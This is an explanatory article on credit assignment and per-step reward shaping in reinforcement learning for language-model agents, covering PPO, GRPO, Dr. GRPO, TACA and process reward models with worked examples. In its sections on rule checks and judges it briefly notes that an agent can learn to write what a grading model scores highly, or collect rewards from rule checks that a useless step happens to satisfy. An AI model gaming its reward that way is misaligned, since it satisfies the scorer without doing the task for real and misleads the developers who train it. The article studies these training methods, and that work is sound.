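# Per-step reward shaping and credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language model agents

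## What are rewards, returns and advantages when a language model acts over many steps?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result with a number, and changing the system so that behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Developers now use it to train language models as agents, which write a response, get something back from a search engine, web page or code interpreter, and repeat until the task ends. Often the only score comes at the end, based on whether the answer is right. Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each step contributed to that score. One response to this problem is reward shaping, in which developers add smaller rewards along the way. Both affect training through a quantity called the advantage.

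### A search agent and its trajectory

An agent that answers factual questions with a search engine might be asked, "In which year did the architect of the Sydney Opera House die?" It writes a query, reads the passages that come back, and answers "2008". Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models of this kind in *Search-R1*. When the model writes the marker that closes a search query, their software runs the query, appends the retrieved passages to the text, and lets the model continue. The loop stops when the model writes a final answer or reaches its limit on actions.

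A step is one response by the model together with the environment's reply. The opera-house attempt has two: the query with its passages, and the answer, after which nothing comes back but the end of the task. The whole sequence of steps in one attempt is a trajectory. (Many papers say "turn" for step and "rollout" for trajectory.)

The state is the situation in which the model acts, and the action is what it does there. Researchers define an action as either one token (a word or piece of a word) or one complete response, and define the state to match. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning, treats the next token as the action and the question plus all the text so far as the state. The action fully determines the next state, which is the old text with one token added. For agents, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026),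 a survey of credit assignment methods, treats the model's complete response as the action. The state then includes the condition of the environment, which the model sees only in part, and the next state depends on what the search engine or web page returns. Under both definitions, the policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model itself, with weights $\theta$, viewed as a rule that gives every possible action a probability in every state.

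The model does not write all the text in a trajectory. Jin and colleagues therefore leave retrieved passages out of the training loss. *CriticSearch* (2025) does the same, computing the loss only on the reasoning, the queries and the final answer. When a paper assigns some number to "every token" of an attempt, the phrase refers to every token the model wrote.

The outcome reward is the reward for success or failure at the end. Jin and colleagues set it to 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. They give no reward for good formatting and don't use a learned model for scoring. Trained with this reward, a seven-billion-parameter model beat retrieval-based baselines by an average of 41% in relative terms, and a three-billion-parameter model beat them by 20%, so models can learn short search tasks from the outcome reward alone. An intermediate reward is any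 reward given before the end, such as 0.2 whenever a query retrieves a passage containing the answer.

The return from a step is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. In the notation of Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, up to a change of letters, it is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards lying further ahead. Suppose the opera-house attempt succeeds. With outcome reward only and $\gamma = 1$, the return is 1 from the query and 1 from the answer. Add the intermediate reward of 0.2 for the query and the returns become 1.2 and 1, since a reward counts towards the step that earned it and the steps before, never the steps after.

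In long tasks, discounting can shrink the effect of a final reward on early steps to almost nothing. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) treats $\gamma$ as a way to reduce noise that also adds bias, because it in effect ignores consequences more than about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away. At $\gamma = 0.9$ that is ten steps, and in a trajectory of 64 steps, a final reward of 1 would add only about 0.001 to the return at the first step. Wang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 in their formulas for language models, which avoids this shrinkage but does not reduce the noise.

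### The policy gradient

Training changes $\theta$ so as to raise the expected return. Policy gradient methods sample some trajectories and estimate from them which way to move the weights. The usual estimator, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, take as their starting point, is an average over the $N$ actions in the sample:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \times \hat A_t$$

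The first factor inside the sum is the direction to move the weights to make the action $a_t$ more probable in the state $s_t$. The second, $\hat A_t$, is a number that estimates the advantage. The update raises the action's log-probability if $\hat A_t$ is positive and lowers it if $\hat A_t$ is negative, and the size of $\hat A_t$ determines how strongly. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a step's advantage applies to each token the model wrote in that step.

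The logarithm comes from rewriting the gradient of the expected return as an average that sampling can estimate. Expected return is the sum, over all possible trajectories, of probability times return. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum is also an average over trajectories. The log-probability of a trajectory is a sum with one term for each action by the model and one for each reply by the environment. The search engine's reply to a given query does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradients of those terms are zero and there is no need to differentiate through the search engine. Rewards from before an action also cancel on average, because the action cannot have caused them. The resulting estimate multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the return from that step onwards. This is REINFORCE,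 which Ronald Williams published in 1992.

Raw returns work badly as multipliers because they make the gradient estimates noisy. Suppose the agent picks one of two queries with equal probability, and the first earns a reward of 11 and the second 10. A single weight, the log-odds of the first query, controls the choice. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to this weight is +0.5 for the first query and −0.5 for the second. Sampling the first query therefore gives an estimate of 0.5 × 11 = 5.5, and sampling the second gives −0.5 × 10 = −5. The average, 0.25, is correct, but each sample of the second query moves the weight far in the wrong direction.

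Subtracting 10.5 from both rewards changes the estimates to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25. The average is unchanged, and in this example there is no noise. The subtracted number is called a baseline. Subtracting it doesn't change the average because the action probabilities sum to one whatever the weights are, so the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the actions, and so does that gradient times a constant. The baseline may depend on the state but not on the action being evaluated, or this argument fails.

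### Value, action-value and advantage

A natural baseline is the return that the model would get on average from where it stands. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the expected return when the policy makes all the choices from $s$ onwards. The action-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return when the first action is $a$ and the policy makes all the choices after that. The advantage is the difference:

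$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The advantage measures whether an action is better or worse than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Schulman and colleagues note in their 2015 paper that using it as the multiplier in the policy gradient gives almost the lowest possible variance.

Suppose the search agent writes a good query half the time and a poor one half the time. It answers correctly in 80% of attempts after a good query and in 20% after a poor one. The starting state has a value of 0.5. A good query has an action-value of 0.8, so its advantage is +0.3, and a poor query has an advantage of −0.3. The state after a good query has a value of 0.8, so a correct answer there has an advantage of +0.2 and a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.8.

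In the attempt with a good query and a wrong answer, the query has an advantage of +0.3 and the answer has an advantage of −0.8. These add up to −0.5, which is the outcome (0) minus the value at the start (0.5). Training with exact advantages would therefore encourage the query and discourage the answer, even though the attempt failed. In practice, exact advantages aren't available, and the common algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate them.

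### A learned critic or a group of attempts

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, the method of the 2017 paper, trains a second network alongside the policy. This critic takes in a state and outputs an estimate of $V(s)$. The basic ingredient of its advantage estimates is the one-step error

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

that is, the reward just received plus the change in the critic's forecast. If the forecast jumps from 0.5 to 0.8 after a good query, the query gets +0.3 long before anyone knows the outcome. PPO usually blends these errors over several steps. (The change in forecast has the same form as potential-based shaping, an intermediate reward equal to the change in a score attached to states.)

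PPO also limits how far one batch of data can move the policy. It divides each action's new probability by its old one and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, Schulman and colleagues got an average of 0.82 with that range and −0.39 with no limit.

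A critic for a language model is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that it is typically a network about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train one to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a reward. The same paper introduced group relative policy optimisation, GRPO, which does without it. GRPO samples $G$ attempts at one task, with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and gives attempt $i$ the advantage

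$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token of the attempt gets this same number. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the probability ratio, and the original version also keeps a penalty for drifting from a reference model. With 64 samples per question, this training raised a seven-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than earlier methods, because an attempt's advantage is defined only relative to other attempts at the same prompt.

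The group mean estimates the value $V$ of the starting state only. GRPO uses the reward of a single attempt as the estimate of the action-value $Q$ at every step of that attempt. It therefore doesn't estimate the value of intermediate states, such as the one after the query and before the answer.

Suppose four attempts at the opera-house question earn outcome rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

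| Attempt | What happened | Outcome reward | GRPO advantage, every token | Without the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good query, right answer | 1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | Poor query, right answer from memory | 1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | Good query, misread passage, wrong answer | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Poor query, wrong answer | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

These figures use a standard deviation that divides by $G$, as Wang and colleagues define it; code that divides by $G-1$ gives ±0.87. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

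The last column of the table belongs to a variant called Dr. GRPO, from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which keeps the subtraction and drops the division:

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

The objection to dividing by the standard deviation is that it gives more weight to tasks with lopsided results. If four of eight attempts succeed, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles every advantage. If only one succeeds, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so dividing by it roughly triples every advantage. Tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails therefore get extra weight, which the goal of maximising expected reward does not justify.

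Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length that GRPO uses to average the loss over tokens. With that division, each token in a wrong 1,000-token response receives a tenth of the penalty that each token in a wrong 100-token response receives. In the Dr. GRPO paper's comparison of the two methods, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics questions, responses under GRPO kept getting longer after the gains in reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers considerably shorter. All five open-source PPO implementations examined in the paper also divide by length, although PPO's own formula does not.

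Part of this has since become standard practice in at least some places. For example, the open model OLMo 3 was trained without dividing by the standard deviation. Zhang uses the name GRPO for the version that subtracts only the mean, so a reader comparing "GRPO" results from two papers should check the formula in each.

### The credit assignment problem

In the four-attempt group, the good query in attempt 1 gets +1 and the equally good query in attempt 3 gets −1, whereas the exact advantage in the earlier example was +0.3 for both. This difficulty long predates language models. In the 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues describe it as the long delay between actions and their effects on reward, and trace the name "credit assignment problem" to Marvin Minsky in 1961. Psychologists who studied animal learning had been calling it the distal reward problem since the 1940s.

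The delay before a reward is longer for agents than for models that answer in one response. According to Zhang's survey, which covers papers up to the end of July 2026, a model solving a mathematics problem in one response writes from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000. Agent trajectories run from 10 to over 100 steps and routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software-engineering setup, the average was about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens, or some 2,000 tokens a step. GRPO with an outcome reward summarises the whole trajectory in one number. Zhang divides credit assignment for agents into finding which step mattered and finding which tokens within that step mattered.

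The survey also defines credit in a way that an experimenter can test. The experimenter restores the environment to its exact state before a step, runs the model's action and, separately, a reference action, lets both continue under the same conditions, and compares the average outcomes. If the reference action is drawn from the model's own policy, the expected difference for a given action is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is again the advantage. This can be hard to do for an agent, because feeding the old text back into the model does not restore a web page or database that has since changed. Scores from critics and judge models are easier to get, but Zhang classes them as proxies until someone has calibrated them against suitable reruns.

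## What does a single reward at the end do to the good and bad steps of an attempt?

Trajectory-level credit gives every step of an attempt the same advantage, so training makes sound steps in a failed attempt less likely and mistakes in a successful one more likely. Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution*, counted how often this credit is wrong in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household chores such as heating an object and putting it away. Early in training, with eight attempts per task and at most 50 steps per attempt, about 22% of the steps in failed attempts made progress on the task, and about 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not. Some of that 65% is probably unavoidable, since an agent looking for a mug has to open a few empty drawers, but GRPO reinforces pointless repetition as strongly as it reinforces this searching.

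The same thing happens in tool use. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), a report on training models to reason with tools, tracked the share of tool calls with errors in attempts that reached the correct answer. Under plain GRPO, the share fell at first and then levelled off at around 15% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 14-billion-parameter one. If the model writes code that crashes, repairs it and gets the right answer, the crash earns the same positive advantage as the repair. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that failed calls left in the agent's context lower its chance of finishing the task, but a successful attempt earns the same outcome reward with or without them.

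*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined failed solutions to hard mathematics problems, each written by the model in a single response and then split into passages of reasoning. A stronger model marked the first mistake in each solution, and more than 60% of these mistakes came after the 50th passage. GRPO would make all the sound passages before the mistake less likely.

An error-free step can still add almost nothing to the chance of success. On 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times each, it succeeded in about 0.1% of fresh attempts and in about 0.07% of attempts that continued from the error-free opening of a failed one. Including the mistaken passage along with the opening barely changed the second figure. By the definition of advantage, both the sound opening and the first mistake were worth roughly nothing on these problems, because the model was almost certain to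 fail anyway. Success rose to 1.56% when the same model replaced the mistaken passage with a better one, which it wrote with access to a reference solution.

### When the errors average out

Averaged over enough samples, trajectory-level credit matches each step's true advantage. The earlier search agent answers correctly in 80% of attempts after a good query and 20% after a poor one. With a baseline of 0.5 and no division by the standard deviation, a good query gets +0.5 in 80% of cases and −0.5 in the other 20%, for an average of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3. A poor query averages −0.3, and both averages equal the exact advantages.

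The final reward also trains the answer step correctly. After a good query, a right answer gets +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5, whereas the exact advantages are +0.2 and −0.8. The first two values are each 0.3 too high, but this offset depends only on the state, not on which answer the model gave, so it acts as a baseline and cancels on average.

The advantage assigned to each step is noisy. For a good query, it has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 across attempts, so averaging two samples reduces the noise to about the size of the signal. A step in a long task that raises the chance of success from 50% to 52% has a mean advantage of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the same reduction needs 625 samples. Long tasks have many such steps, and the agent rarely returns to exactly the same state, so the averaging has to happen across situations that are only similar.

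This fits the rule of thumb in *InT* that credit assignment is usually not a problem when responses are short and the model succeeds often enough for its successes to be compared with its failures, but can become a serious bottleneck as attempts get longer. Training can also do harm before the averages stabilize. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) points to an effect called lazy likelihood displacement, in which indiscriminate negative feedback suppresses valid steps just because they appear in failed attempts.

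### Tool calls that collect negative credit

Failed attempts often contain a different mix of tokens from successful ones, so positive and negative advantages are spread unevenly across kinds of token. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) analyzes this imbalance for tool calls, starting from a training run in which a three-billion-parameter model learned to solve competition mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, from the outcome reward alone. Validation accuracy rose to 38.95% after 200 updates and then fell to 26.64% after 500, below the 35% of a reference without tools.

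The model kept using Python. Between the first 200 updates and the last 300, the share of attempts with at least one tool call rose from 67.8% to 72.1%, but the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69.4% to 48.4%. The average number of calls rose from 1.13 to 2.03 in wrong attempts and stayed at around 1.15 in right ones.

The training method in this run is called MT-GRPO, for multi-turn GRPO. Unlike a 2025 method with the same name, which adds rewards for single steps, it uses only the outcome reward. It differs from ordinary GRPO only in that it counts each attempt's reward once per step when computing the group's mean and standard deviation, so an attempt with four steps counts four times. Every token the model wrote in an attempt then gets the same advantage.

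Suppose a group has one correct attempt with 2 steps and 15 tool-call tokens per step, and one incorrect attempt with 4 steps and 30 tool-call tokens per step. Counted by step, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 1/3 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the advantages are (1 − 1/3)/0.47 = +1.41 and (0 − 1/3)/0.47 = −0.71. Adding up the advantages of all the tool-call tokens gives the total tool credit:

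| Attempt | Steps | Tool tokens per step | Tool tokens in all | Advantage | Tool credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 15 | 30 | +1.41 | +42.4 |
| Incorrect | 4 | 30 | 120 | −0.71 | −84.9 |
| Both | 6 | | 150 | | −42.4 |

The total is about −42, before division by the number of tokens in the group. The advantages balance when summed over steps, since 2 × 1.41 − 4 × 0.71 is zero up to rounding. They don't balance over tool tokens because the incorrect attempt has more of them per step. If it had used 15 per step like the correct one, its tool credit would have been −42.4 and the total would have been zero, even though it made twice as many steps.

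The general formula follows from the same arithmetic. Let $M^+$ and $M^-$ be the number of steps in the group's correct and incorrect attempts, and $\bar m^+$ and $\bar m^-$ the average number of tool tokens per step in each. The advantages are $\sqrt{M^-/M^+}$ for correct attempts and $-\sqrt{M^+/M^-}$ for incorrect ones. Multiplying each by its number of tool tokens, $M^+\bar m^+$ or $M^-\bar m^-$, and adding gives

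$$\text{total tool credit} = \sqrt{M^+M^-}\,\left(\bar m^+ - \bar m^-\right)$$

In the example this is √8 × (15 − 30) = −42.4. The square root is always positive, so the total is negative exactly when incorrect attempts contain more tool tokens per step than correct ones. It can be negative even if most attempts in the group are correct. This result holds when the group contains both correct and incorrect attempts, rewards are 0 or 1, and the update is the first on fresh samples, before PPO-style clipping has any effect.

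Ordinary GRPO counts each attempt once, so it would give advantages of +1 and −1 here and a total of 30 − 120 = −90. The total's sign then depends on tool tokens per attempt instead of per step, so a longer failed attempt is enough to make it negative.

In the failing run, correct attempts had 24 fewer tool tokens per step than incorrect ones over the first 200 updates, and 122 fewer over the last 300. Of the 500 batches, correct attempts had fewer tool tokens per step in 468, and total tool credit was negative in 404. In runs on four mathematics datasets, with training accuracy from 31% to 78%, correct attempts also had between 127 and 185 fewer tool tokens per step.

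### The weight of long failures

The size and even the sign of the total also depend on how the training code averages over tokens. Token averaging takes the mean over all the tokens in a batch, so an attempt with eight times as many tokens has eight times the weight. Averaging within each attempt first, and then across attempts, gives every attempt the same weight.

Suppose the correct attempt in the example is 200 tokens long and the incorrect one 1,600, with tool tokens making up 15% of the correct attempt and 7.5% of the incorrect one. Weighting the attempts equally gives a tool credit of (0.15 × 1.41 − 0.075 × 0.71)/2, or about +0.08. Averaging over all tokens gives −42.4/1,800, or about −0.02, so the choice of average changes the sign of the credit. In general, the token average minus the per-attempt average equals the covariance between an attempt's length and its tool credit per token,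 divided by the mean length.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* applied both averages to each of its 500 batches. Length weighting turned positive tool credit negative in 368 batches (73.6%) and negative credit positive in only five. Credit was positive under both averages in 91 batches and negative under both in 36. Changing only the average therefore raised the share of batches with negative tool credit from 8.2% to 80.8%.

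Token averaging isn't necessarily a mistake, because averaging within each attempt brings back the division by length that Dr. GRPO removed to stop wrong answers from growing longer. The policy gradient also sums over all the actions in a trajectory, so a long attempt should carry more weight than a short one. The 73.6% shows that the choice of averaging, which papers often mention only in passing, matters a lot, but it doesn't show which choice is right.

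### Retries, and what negative credit does to them

Failed attempts are long partly because the model tries again after an error. At the end of the failing run, the model made another tool call in the next step 89.4% of the time after a failed first call, compared with 11.9% after a successful one. It went on to write a median of 2,048 tokens after a failure and 107 after a success. Wrong attempts also had more retries than right ones in all six settings the study compared, from 60.6% against 36.0% for the three-billion-parameter model on mathematics to 85.3% against 78.1% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. If the final answer is wrong, a retry that runs without error gets the same negative advantage as the call that crashed.

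Retries can collect negative total credit without becoming less likely, because total credit is a sum of advantages, while an update is a sum of advantages times gradients. Suppose a call has just crashed in each of ten attempts. The model retries with probability 0.9, so nine attempts retry and one gives up, and all ten fail with an advantage of −0.7. As in the two-query example of the previous section, a single weight, the log-odds of retrying, controls the choice. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.1 for a retry and −0.9 for giving up. The nine retries contribute 9 × 0.1 × −0.7 = −0.63 to the update, and the attempt that gave up contributes −0.9 × −0.7 = +0.63. These cancel, so the probability of retrying stays the same even though the retries collected a total credit of −6.3.

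The cancellation happens only if the sample includes the rare alternative. If all ten attempts retry, the update changes the weight by −0.7 and makes retrying less likely for no good reason. So if negative total credit does harm, it does so through small samples. That may be why tool use didn't decline in the failing run, even though four batches in five had negative tool credit. The quality of the calls did decline. The study's explanation, that negative credit eroded the model's ability to write working code, is plausible, but these measurements come from one run in which many things changed together. A better test would be to correct the credit and see whether the quality of the calls still declines.

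### TACA

The remedy in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* is Transition-Aware Credit Assignment, or TACA, which adds three parts to MT-GRPO.

Advantage Projection computes the mean advantage of all the tool-call tokens in a group and, if it is negative, adds its absolute value to each token's advantage. In the example the mean is −42.4/150 = −0.28. Adding 0.28 raises the correct attempt's tool tokens from +1.41 to +1.70 and the incorrect attempt's from −0.71 to −0.42, which brings the total to zero. The difference between the two attempts is still 2.12, and tokens outside tool calls keep their old advantages. This is the smallest change, measured by the sum of squared changes, that makes the total non-negative.

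A uniform shift in tool credit works as a small bonus for calling a tool in any group where that credit was negative. When the model chooses between calling Python and answering, the shift applies to the marker that opens a tool call but not to the marker that opens an answer. Because the shift depends on the action, it doesn't cancel as a baseline would.

Decision Contrast acts on that same choice. It takes the mean reward of the attempts that used a tool, subtracts the mean reward of those that answered directly, and shrinks the result if either kind is rare:

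$$U = \frac{n}{n+\eta}\,\left(\bar R_{\text{tool}} - \bar R_{\text{direct}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts of the rarer kind, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the difference in success rates is shrunk. Suppose three of six tool-using attempts succeed and neither of two direct answers does. The difference is 0.5 and $n$ is 2, so with $\eta = 2$ the contrast $U$ is 0.25. TACA multiplies $U$ by a fixed weight, then adds the result to the advantage of the markers that open tool calls and subtracts it from the advantage of the markers that open direct answers. If direct answers do better on a problem, $U$ is negative and the two adjustments reverse.

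Supervised Replay stores tool-calling responses from past attempts with correct final answers, each with the context in which the model wrote it. At every update, it samples up to 32 of these responses and trains the model to reproduce their tool calls through ordinary supervised learning.

After training on mathematics problems, TACA had a higher average over six benchmarks than MT-GRPO for all four models tested. The average rose from 28.6% to 33.2% for Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters, from 39.9% to 43.5% at three billion and from 42.6% to 46.0% at seven billion. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 13.6% to 15.2%. With the smallest Qwen model, TACA also raised the average unit-test score on coding problems from 42.0 to 53.7 and success in WebShop from 56.8% to 67.2%. GiGPO, which gives each step its own advantage, reached 65.0% in WebShop. Dr. GRPO, the other way of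 changing the normalisation, raised the mathematics average only slightly, to 29.0%.

It is harder to tell how much of this supports the negative-credit explanation. Removing Advantage Projection from TACA reduced the smallest Qwen model's 4.61-point gain by 2.97 points, so the correction seems to matter. Removing replay reduced the gain slightly more, by 3.03 points, even though replay gives the model extra practice at writing calls that worked rather than correcting credit. The study didn't test Advantage Projection alone. It used one training seed, and its largest model had seven billion parameters.

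Its training curves for TACA also stop at 100 updates, but the failing run, which used a larger model and different problems, began to decline only after 200. Over those 100 updates, the model trained with ReTool, another method for training tool use, used tools in 1.5% of attempts, compared with 75.8% for TACA. Their training accuracy was almost equal, at 49.2% for ReTool and 48.1% for TACA. TACA clearly keeps the model calling Python. The benefit appears on the held-out benchmarks, where ReTool averaged 28.6%.

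### Groups with no success at all

All of this assumes that a group contains both successes and failures. In an all-fail group, where no attempt succeeds, every advantage is zero, however good some of the steps were. With $n$ independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$, the chance of getting mixed results is $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$. For groups of eight:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Share of groups with mixed results |
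|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99.4% | 4.7% |

*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), which argues that outcome-only training can be enough for long tasks, describes the same collapse on hard tasks early in training and on mastered tasks late in training.

Three of the rates in the table come from real training data. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 3,200 software-engineering tasks by difficulty for an eight-billion-parameter agent. Before reinforcement learning, the agent solved 99.4% of the 342 easy tasks, 0.5% of the 1,087 medium ones and 0.2% of the 1,771 hard ones. At each level, fewer than one in twenty groups of eight attempts would have contained both successes and failures, and the share is even lower if tasks within a level differ in difficulty. GRPO still raised the solve rate to 10.9% on the medium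 tasks and 6.4% on the hard ones, so the agent could learn from a sparse signal. Some of that improvement presumably carried over from one task to another.

Yang, Bai and colleagues report that on hard mathematics problems, more than 80% of groups had no success at the start of training. But they chose the problems for their difficulty, taking most from collections filtered to keep only those the model had failed in all of 64 or 128 earlier attempts. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* that early in training on ALFWorld, which had no such filter, most groups also had no success.

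They also show how quickly the problem grows with the length of the task. Suppose success takes $H$ right actions in a row, and the model picks the right one with probability $\varepsilon$ each time. An attempt succeeds with probability $\varepsilon^H$, so the expected number of groups of size $K$ before the first success is at least $\varepsilon^{-H}/K$. If $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and $K = 8$, a ten-step task takes about 128 groups and a twenty-step task about 131,000. The calculation assumes that the model doesn't improve before its first success, which is pessimistic if it is also learning from easier tasks. Dividing the outcome reward more finely among the steps would not reduce the number of groups needed, because when every attempt in a group fails, the return from every step is zero.

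## Where do rewards for single steps come from?

When every attempt in a group fails, the model can still learn if single steps earn their own rewards. Developers get these rewards from fixed rules, models that score steps, increases in the likelihood of the right answer, or an overseer's judgment. Each is a proxy for a step's real effect on the outcome and can reward a step that doesn't help.

### Checks by rule

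The step rewards that are easiest to compute come from checks that a program can make, such as whether a tool call ran without an error or whether a retrieved passage contains the reference answer. These checks are narrow, since a tool call can run without an error and still be useless. Suppose the search agent needs two queries for the opera-house question, one to find that Jørn Utzon was the architect and one to find that Utzon died in 2008. A rule that looks for "2008" in the passages gives the first query no reward, even though the second query depended on it. The same rule would reward a query that happened to find a page about a concert in 2008.

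*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews some earlier methods that reward a query for retrieving passages that annotators marked as relevant. These methods credit the first query too, but they require annotated passages.

Many agent tasks have no obvious rule for scoring a single step. Of the 42 papers Zhang coded in detail for a survey of credit assignment, 32 propose mechanisms to address the difficulty of checking intermediate steps. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and then uses the back button. The click was a poor choice, but it barely set the agent back, so marking it "wrong" is a poor guide to whether the attempt will succeed.

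### Process reward models and judges

A process reward model scores single steps. The first ones, from 2022 and 2023, scored steps in mathematical solutions, and people labelled their training data. *DeepSeekMath* then added such scores to GRPO. Its process-supervision version scores every step of each response, normalises the scores over the group, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. In the paper's experiments, this version did better than GRPO with outcome rewards alone.

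To avoid hand labelling, researchers began to estimate a step's worth by letting the model continue from it several times. Xi and colleagues describe the common rule, which labels a step 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. This takes a lot of compute, since eight continuations from each step of a 30-step attempt require 240 extra runs. The labels are also crude. With eight continuations, a step from which the agent succeeds 10% of the time gets the label 1 in 57% of cases, and steps with a 50% or 90% chance of success both get it almost every time.

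AgentPRM itself scores two things. Promise is the chance of success after the step, which is the action-value $Q$. Progress is the change in promise since the previous step:

$$\text{progress}_t = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

Progress equals the advantage only if the environment's replies are fully predictable, as Xi and colleagues assume. With a real search engine, a lucky reply to one query would raise the progress of the step after it. They train on recorded attempts and need no continuations, because the model's own forecasts at later steps help set the target for each earlier step, much as in PPO's critic.

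AgentPRM tests its scorer mainly by using it to choose among candidate actions, not to supply rewards in training. In the largest search, the agent kept the eight best partial attempts and tried eight next actions from each. With a three-billion-parameter agent, AgentPRM reached 76.0 on WebShop, compared with 54.5 for a scorer trained on promise alone and 57.0 for one trained on final outcomes. On TextCraft, a crafting game, the figures were 56.7, 44.3 and 43.3. On BabyAI, a grid world, AgentPRM and the promise-only scorer were almost level. A larger search can also make results worse when the scorer is poor. With a half-billion-parameter agent on WebShop, the outcome-trained scorer's result fell from 19.5 to 8.0 as the search grew from two-by-two to eight-by-eight.

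An evaluator can score steps better if it has information that the agent lacks. *SWEET-RL* (2025) gives its step evaluator information that is available only during training, such as a reference solution. The paper introduces ColBench, a benchmark in which an agent works with a user over several exchanges to create something, and reports a significant improvement on it over earlier multi-step methods. The approach requires the extra information for every training task.

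Developers can also ask a general language model to grade each step instead of training a scorer. A group of eight 50-step attempts then requires 400 judgments. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* that the grades can be noisy and inconsistent across domains. An agent can also learn to write what the grading model scores highly.

A judge that reads only the transcript may also lack the facts it needs. Zhang proves that a log of text, actions and outcomes can be too little to determine even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent sees screenshots that the log omits. It clicks a coupon button when the page shows a sale, which is half the time, and skips the button otherwise. Every attempt succeeds. Perhaps clicking always works and skipping fails only during sales, so clicking raises the average success rate by 50 points.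 Or perhaps skipping always works and clicking fails only when there is no sale, so clicking lowers it by 50 points. Both explanations fit the log, so a judge can't use the log alone to determine which is true.

### Implicit step rewards

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, propose a method called iStar that needs neither step labels nor a judge for each step. It trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, to favour successful attempts over failed ones, and computes step rewards from that model's probabilities. The reward for the action $a_t$ is

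$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, x)}$$

where $x$ is the task, $o_{1:t}$ is what the agent has observed so far, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent's policy before the current update, and $\beta$ sets the scale. With $\beta = 0.05$, the setting in their experiments, an action that the second model finds twice as likely as the old policy does earns 0.05 × log 2, or about +0.035. An action that it finds half as likely earns −0.035.

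The second model learns by direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a method for training a language model on pairs of texts in which one is preferred. Here each pair holds a better and a worse attempt at the same task. Let $S^+$ and $S^-$ be the sums of the step rewards in the two attempts. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma(S^+ - S^-)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better attempt's total rises above the other's.

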